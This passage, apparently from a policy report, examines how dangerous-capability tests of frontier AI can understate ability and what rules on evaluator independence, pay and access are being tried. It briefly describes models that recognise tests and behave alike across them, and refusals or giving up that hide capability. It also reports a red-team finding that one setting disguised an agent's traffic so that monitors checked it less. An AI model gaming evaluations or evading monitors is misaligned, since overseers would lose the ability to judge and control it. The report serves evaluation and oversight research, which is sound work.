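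Capture-recapture needs lists, but many dangerous-capability tests end in a single yes or no. Repeating those tests still helps. The 44-hour search in the earlier example missed a capability 42% of the time, and a null result left a 15% risk that the model had it. Two independent teams of that quality would both miss the capability about 17% of the time, and if both found nothing, the risk would fall to about 7%. If the second team borrowed the first team's scaffold and prompts, the risk might stay close to 15%. Kaur adds that repetition also helps little if the model recognises tests and follows one strategy in all of them, because the results are then not independent.

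If the second team finds a capability that the first team missed, working out why would mean changing one condition at a time. If the first team finds it when given another month, that team had too little time. If a different team finds it with the original budget, the explanation is more likely to be skill, effort or willingness.

### Reading the transcripts

Unlike a score, a transcript often shows why a model failed. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (October 2025) examined 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 hacking tasks. One model refused in 10% of its attempts. Another triggered its provider's filter for policy violations in 30%. Several often gave up on hard tasks, and about 30% of their messages said in some form that the task couldn't be solved. Two models used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required one in every turn. A tester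 who read only the pass rates would have mistaken all of this for a lack of ability.

Faults in the test itself can also cause large underestimates. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list cases in which a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and overly strict marking led to a 17% underestimate for Opus 4.5. They also studied a benchmark in which models act as customer-service agents for an airline. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led to an underestimate of nearly 50% in reliability, measured by how often a model succeeds in all five attempts at a task.

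A complete log also shows how the testers behaved. If it has one attempt per task at the default settings, they made little effort. If runs repeatedly stop at the token limit, they lacked money or time. A lack of skill is harder to see, because the log doesn't include tools the testers never thought to install, and only a reader who knows more than they do will notice what is missing.

Deliberate underperformance is even harder to detect. A tester who leaves out a scaffold she expects to work produces the same log as one who never thought of it. But she may have tried the scaffold on a few tasks before dropping it. Reviewers could see this in a log that includes abandoned experiments, so they should ask for those as well as the final runs.

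The length of a test log is a poor measure of effort. Kaur supposes that an unsafe model would fail on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. One round of a skilled attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 of those prompts. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, but they show why a buyer who pays per prompt could get a long log and learn almost nothing.

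Some of AISI's transcripts were as long as a novel, so no team could read thousands of them closely. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide from AISI and its US counterpart, explains how researchers can use AI models to search for patterns such as refusals. It advises combining these tools with human oversight and validation. A person should label a sample by hand and check that the tool's labels match. Otherwise, the tool could miss refusals and lead the team to accept a faulty test.

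### When the curve is still rising

Plotting score against effort shows whether the testers stopped too soon. Effort can be measured in tokens, as AISI did, or in attempts or hours of a tester's work. Suppose a tester's best score is 20% after 10 hours, 31% after 20 and 42% after 40. Each doubling of her time has added 11 points, so 80 hours might well yield 53%. Her score of 42% therefore mostly reflects when she stopped testing. METR was in a similar position when it finished testing OpenAI's first o1 models.

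McFadyen and colleagues suggest a way to measure how steep the curve is where testing stops. If *S*(*T*) is the score at the final budget *T*, the slope is

*g* = [*S*(*T*) − *S*(*T*/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million has a slope of about 10, so it might gain another 10 points with 500 million. McFadyen and colleagues describe growth as weak if the slope is below 1.

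By this standard, all ten models tested on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. All six models tested on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, were also still improving at the limit of 10 million. The final scores therefore underestimated what the models could do.

A flat curve is more reassuring but can mislead. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the curves had levelled off for two of the five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, probably levelled off because it was already completing most of the attack.

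The test setup can also flatten a curve. McFadyen and colleagues mention limits on the number of turns, timeouts and poor handling of long histories. A curve can also be flat for one kind of effort while rising for another. On HealthBench, the medical test where extra tokens hardly helped, letting models submit more than one answer raised the success rate by 14 points, though part of that gain came from counting each model's best answer, which a patient couldn't pick out so easily.

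Curves are therefore good at revealing low effort and tight budgets but much worse at revealing a lack of skill, because a poor scaffold can produce a flat curve well below the model's real ability. For example, more attempts with Meta's original prompt would probably never have matched the scores that models reached with Naptime. A tester who wants a low score could exploit this by choosing a weak method, running it until the curve flattens, and publishing the curve as proof of thoroughness.

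AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports how many tasks they solve at each, so that readers can tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because the budget ran out.

### Checklists and reporting standards

Outsiders can check records of effort only if testers keep and share them, and three sets of guidance say what those records should contain.

The AI Security Institute published its checklist for elicitation experiments in July 2025. The institute asks researchers to run a pilot, choose a baseline and decide on the type of analysis. They should fix glaring failures, make sure the model has suitable tools and try every prompting technique that might help. They also have to report what didn't work, partly so that colleagues don't repeat it. The institute calls elicitation part science and part craft, and treats its advice on the more creative parts as evolving norms.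 The checklist should prevent low effort and basic mistakes by people who want to do well, but they still have to work out for themselves which scaffold to invent.

After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for what developers publish about written and automated tests of chemical and biological ability. To get full credit for elicitation, a report has to describe the prompts, tools and any further training in detail, and give the maximum time or tokens allowed. It also has to state how hard the testers tried to get around the model's safeguards, for instance in hours. Other criteria cover whether the testers tried different conditions, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, a third party can confirm that it exists.

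Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies couldn't have written them to fit it.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met, on its best-documented test |
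|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation or specified what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. Much of the rest would be easy to fix, because at least one company already did it. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in at least one report.

Missing details can hide real differences between models. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of practical virology. OpenAI had used an easier format in which models picked one right answer. When the test's designers asked for every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI mentioned the format, and the designers hadn't yet published their recommended method, but readers couldn't know that it might have hidden an improvement.

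STREAM grades how well a company reports a test, so a company could get full marks for honestly reporting a poor test. Readers of that report could at least discount the null result themselves.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from Britain, the United States, the European Union and seven other members. In July 2026 it issued *Best Practice*, its joint advice for third-party evaluators. The network advises evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, to keep full logs, and to read the transcripts of failed runs. They should also compare early results with the developer's published scores, since a large difference may mean that they are testing a badly configured copy of the model.

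Two of the recommendations could make it harder for testers to hold back deliberately. The record of discarded settings would show if a tester had tried a strong scaffold and dropped it. The document also endorses preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they start work with the model. If a tester had preregistered 20 attempts with a debugger but made only one, without the debugger, she would have to explain why. She could still preregister a weak test, but a reviewer could object before anyone knew the result.

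According to the document, evaluators should also tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. This removes the luck that may have inflated Palisade Research's 92% score on InterCode-CTF. But attackers tune their methods too, so evaluators should report their scores on both sets.

The network limited its advice to automated tests that already exist. It left out tests in which a model acts over many steps, uplift trials, attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results, although much of the document would apply to some of these. Release decisions increasingly depend on the kinds of testing it left out. The network also left open what evaluators should do first when they can't do everything, and whether a version of a test that takes fewer resources counts as good practice.

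### How large should a safety margin be?

Even careful testers can miss something, so a developer can leave a safety margin by acting before a model's measured score reaches the dangerous level. Google does this with its alert thresholds.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, explain where margins fit in a formal argument that a model can't do serious hacking. They say testers should keep improving their prompts, tools and training until they see no more easily fixable failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Independent reviewers should then read the transcripts. But some attackers keep their best techniques secret, and a government may have a private collection of software flaws to train a model on. Goemans and colleagues would set thresholds conservatively to allow for this, but they don't say by how much.

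The right size depends on the elicitation gap. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of *D* and the developer acts at *D* − *M*, the margin *M* has to satisfy

*M* ≥ *G* + *P*,

where *G* is the elicitation gap and *P* is how much the model could improve before the next test. Suppose a hacking test indicates danger at 60% and the developer acts at 50%. A model scores 45%, so the developer releases it and makes no further changes. If the gap is 8 points, skilled attackers could get 53% and the margin has worked. If the gap is 25 points, they could get 70%. The developer can't tell these cases apart unless it has some estimate of the gap, and without one its 10-point margin is a guess.

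Planted capabilities, a second team or the slope of an effort curve could each provide an estimate of the gap, although none captures all of it. Past cases are a poor substitute. If the developer allowed for a gap of 42 points, the size Palisade found for GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, it would have to act at a score of 18%, which many harmless models would probably reach. The gap also varies between models, as it did with Naptime, so a margin that was large enough for the last model may be much too small for the next.

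Tying the margin to a measured gap would give developers a reason to test well, because each point they cut from the gap would let them raise the alert level, the score at which they must act, by one point. A large enough margin can make up for low effort, short deadlines and lack of skill. But it offers little protection against people who deliberately hold back and know the alert level, since they can keep weakening the test until the model scores below it.

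## Which rules on independence, pay and time are being tried?

A developer that chooses, pays and schedules its own testers can get a weak test even if no one cheats. Most of the rules that would limit these powers date from late 2025 or later. Evaluators have begun to follow the disclosure rules, but proposals to stop developers from choosing their own testers have made much less progress.

### Who counts as independent

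The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that want to improve outside testing of AI. Transluce founded and chairs it. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to December 4, 2025.

Under the AEF-1 standard, the developer can't have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and evaluators must disclose their conflicts of interest. Anyone who directly owns shares in the developer, or whose immediate family does, should stay out of the evaluation. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the standard's other main conditions are that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time, and that they control the methods and the presentation of results.

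SecureBio has published an account of how it applies the AEF-1 standard. It asks developers for a version of the model without safety training or filters, and states in its report when its access was too limited to judge something important. Developers can mark confidential business information in a draft but can't remove an unfavourable result. If SecureBio cuts anything, it tells readers whether the cut affects its conclusions. METR and Transluce have also used AEF-1 in published reports. This is progress, since the METR reports in the *Audit Cards* study had no details about conflicts of interest.

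*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes several gaps in the standard, however. The checklist question is whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so the answer can be no for someone who left the company last month or is negotiating a job there. Bak-Coleman found an example of each at METR. One of the people who assessed Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with the company about a job, and a recent OpenAI employee helped with a report that covered OpenAI. METR disclosed the job talks, but the checklist answer was still no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

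Testers who are discussing a job with the company are a bigger worry for capability testing than former employees, because hoping to be hired gives them a direct reason to stop early. A former employee may still feel loyal to the company, but she also knows how its staff get the best results from a model.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although evaluators must disclose any shares a competitor holds in them. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, which received an investment from Anthropic in 2025, but he found no evidence that Anthropic controls it. A rival's influence would, if anything, give a tester a reason to search harder, so this loophole is less likely to hide a capability than to make an alarming result less credible.

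Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), reported that many of the Forum's members share donors and personnel with one another and with AI companies. For example, one METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Shared donors and friendships are harder to regulate than jobs and stockholdings, because almost everyone with the right skills has them.

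### Pay that doesn't depend on the result

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Its signatories, who include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, want evaluators who work inside AI companies to refuse any payment or reward that depends on what they find. SecureBio already follows this rule. It asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and discloses which arrangement applies. OpenAI's terms for outside testers also prohibit payments or rewards that depend on their findings.

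The ban removes a reason to cheat, but it doesn't give testers a reason to look harder. A buyer could do that by paying them for finding planted capabilities, since that payment wouldn't depend on their conclusions about the developer's real model.

The open letter's demand for secure funding could increase testers' effort more than the ban. The letter calls for funding that evaluators can trust to continue after an unflattering report, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. In the worked example, fear of losing future work cut the search to 44 hours. An open letter can't guarantee anyone's income, but if secure funding removed that fear completely, the tester would search for about 133 hours.

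### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a common fund into which each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the testers and pay them, and testers would have to rotate between companies. Even $10 million would pay for five laboratory trials like Active Site's.

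Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could get the fund started, but the fund would then depend on the companies' goodwill. A company that disliked the choice of testers could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into a trust that it can't revoke, but the board still needs more money from Meta to keep going.

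*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, published in November 2026, proposes making payment compulsory by law. The proposal is modeled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies and is funded by fees on those companies. One body would license evaluators, and a separately governed administrator would assign them to developers and pay them. Evaluators would submit testing plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were technically good enough. A developer could object to an evaluator who had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but couldn't pick a replacement.

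This is close to the Gujarat reforms, except that evaluators would compete or take turns instead of being assigned at random. The fund would also reserve money for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. This reserve may be the most useful part of the plan for catching missed capabilities, because a tester who expects a second team to check her work has more to lose by stopping early.

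Under the payment rule, the administrator would pay evaluators for reaching milestones if they followed their plan and justified any changes. This protects a tester who finds nothing, but it also pays one who carries out a weak plan exactly as written. Many of Palisade Research's gains on InterCode-CTF came from faults it discovered by reading logs, which nobody could have listed in advance. So the people approving the plans would need enough skill to reject a poor one and to allow extra time when something unexpected came up.

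Nobody has set up such a fund for AI testing. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) also calls for a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, so the idea has support beyond its original proposers.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

Testers paid by a fund still need the developer to give them access to an unreleased model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees who assess similar risks. The evaluators would be embedded with the developer continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have to give them a reason for refusing any request.

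Charnock and colleagues think evaluators could read the developer's own elicitation logs, among other records. That would make it much harder to weaken a test deliberately, because an evaluator who had read the logs and talked to the engineers would know which scaffold worked best and could see whether the official danger test had used a worse one.

Two assessments in 2026 suggest what this access adds. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one setting disguised the source of an agent's traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from inside the company. They needed six days on site instead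 of the two they had planned. They spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, but they couldn't query the model involved.

Neither assessment looked for dangerous capabilities. Charnock and colleagues also focus on risks from companies' internal use of AI, as do the pilots OpenAI announced in November. Employee-like access could improve capability tests too, but nobody has shown by how much.

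The arrangement could fail if the developer decides when an assessment takes place, because it may invite evaluators only when it expects good news. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the visit. They think this might persuade reluctant companies to take part but acknowledge that it would keep bad findings from the public. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may also become less critical. US banking law partly addresses this problem by barring some senior examiners for a year from taking paid work with a bank they supervised.

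Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the visits may achieve little if the findings carry no weight in the company's decisions.

### Reporting that the evidence is insufficient

A developer can currently deny testers the access they need and benefit from the resulting null result. To remedy this, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that independent verification organisations be able to conclude that the evidence was insufficient. These organisations are licensed outside bodies that check whether AI systems meet set criteria. Their conclusion would count as a valid finding if they supported it well, and an arbitrator would make binding decisions in disputes about access.

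This could change a developer's incentives. Suppose a regulator accepts a null result only if it leaves less than a 5% chance that the model has the dangerous capability. With the numbers from the worked example, a tester would need to search for about 105 hours to meet that standard. A developer that allowed only 44 hours would get a verdict of "insufficient evidence" instead of a clean result, so it would have a reason to allow more time. The regulator would need to estimate how productive the tester's search was, perhaps by using planted capabilities.

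A finding of insufficient evidence has little force if the developer can launch the model anyway. According to the paper, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have the government act only when an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, so this finding wouldn't trigger action. A lazy evaluator could also use the finding to avoid a difficult search, so the requirement to support it well matters.

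*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that would make the depth of an audit easier to see. They run from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would hold up even against deception. According to a blog post by the security firm RockCyber, the paper recommends the first level as a baseline now and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and considers the top two not yet feasible. With these levels, customers and insurers could reward a company for accepting a deeper audit. But they could learn little about an auditor's skill from a level that describes access and duration, because an auditor with excellent access can still use a poor scaffold.

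### Time and qualifications in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Koivula and Tlaie note that this requirement applies only in specified situations. Fortune (2026) reported that developers whose models could pose systemic risks must also give outside evaluators free access.

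The Code is voluntary. Fortune describes it as a kind of blueprint for complying with the EU's AI Act, which is law, and says the Act doesn't explicitly call for audits of how companies test their models. A company that doesn't sign the Code can try to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The quoted wording requires the company to ensure that the evaluation happens, so the company presumably chooses the evaluator. People can also disagree about what "adequately qualified" and "independent" mean. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on both questions and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

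A test is one way to define a qualification. The November paper on verification organisations recommends certifying individual evaluators through proficiency tests, some hidden among their ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do. Hiding tests is much the same idea as mixing planted capabilities into a tester's workload. No institution yet exists to run such a scheme for AI evaluators.

Rules on time are vaguer. AEF-1 calls for sufficient time to do a thorough assessment, and SecureBio discloses how long it had access and whether a lack of time affected its judgement. Disclosure helps readers discount a rushed null result, but it doesn't give evaluators more time. A fixed minimum number of days would be easier to enforce, though the right number depends on the task. Placing evaluators permanently inside the company would help more, because they could learn its systems and build their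 tools long before a launch date was set.

### Why developers hesitate

Charnock and colleagues expect developers to worry that evaluators inside a company might overhear secrets or see systems unrelated to their work, then take what they learned to a competitor. This concern has some merit, but remote testing has security risks too, since it often means exposing the credentials for a sensitive model over the internet. On site, evaluators can use company laptops in supervised rooms. If they had to wait long enough before joining a competitor, they might even be less of a risk than employees, who can often move to one directly.

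Developers may also fear the legal consequences of an assessment. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could likewise order a developer to hand over an evaluator's findings. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that agrees to one takes on risks that its competitors avoid. That seems a better reason to make assessments compulsory than to avoid them.

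Embedded assessments are a smaller burden for the companies than for the evaluators. A developer has to vet its visitors, supervise them and answer their questions, but much of this resembles hiring a new employee. Only a few organisations can do these assessments, and they may have to take people away from testing models before release, so more embedded assessments could weaken capability tests until the field grows. Strict rules on independence would further reduce the supply of evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues think it would be a mistake to exclude everyone with past ties to a developer.

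The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, is less specific. It supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and says they should fit their purpose. That flexibility could save scarce testers for the riskiest models, but it also lets each developer decide when an assessment is appropriate.

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The nearest deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards exist. *Key Institutional Considerations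 for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* criticises the accord for endorsing a system in which developers choose and pay for their own evaluations.

Some US states have gone further. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California will let evaluators apply for official status but doesn't require developers to use them. Connecticut is running a pilot in which companies that pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies another reason to prefer a lenient evaluator. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

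Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who would do the assessment |
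|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with six companies committed | An outside auditor that the company hires |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | "Adequately qualified independent" evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | A competent, financially independent auditor that the company retains |
| California SB 813 | Law, but no company has to be assessed | Evaluators with official status, if a company wants one |
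| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill, introduced in July and since revised | As introduced, an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department, every six months |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to take the choice of tester away from developers, because the evaluators would work for the government. Illinois regulates the auditor's finances but still lets the developer pick the auditor. The November survey of US laws and bills lists none that would assign auditors to companies or pay them from a common fund.

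Licensing is a partial substitute because it would stop a developer from hiring someone plainly unqualified, but not from looking for the most lenient licensed evaluator. Gujarat's auditors were all certified, but certification didn't make their reports honest while the plants chose and paid them.
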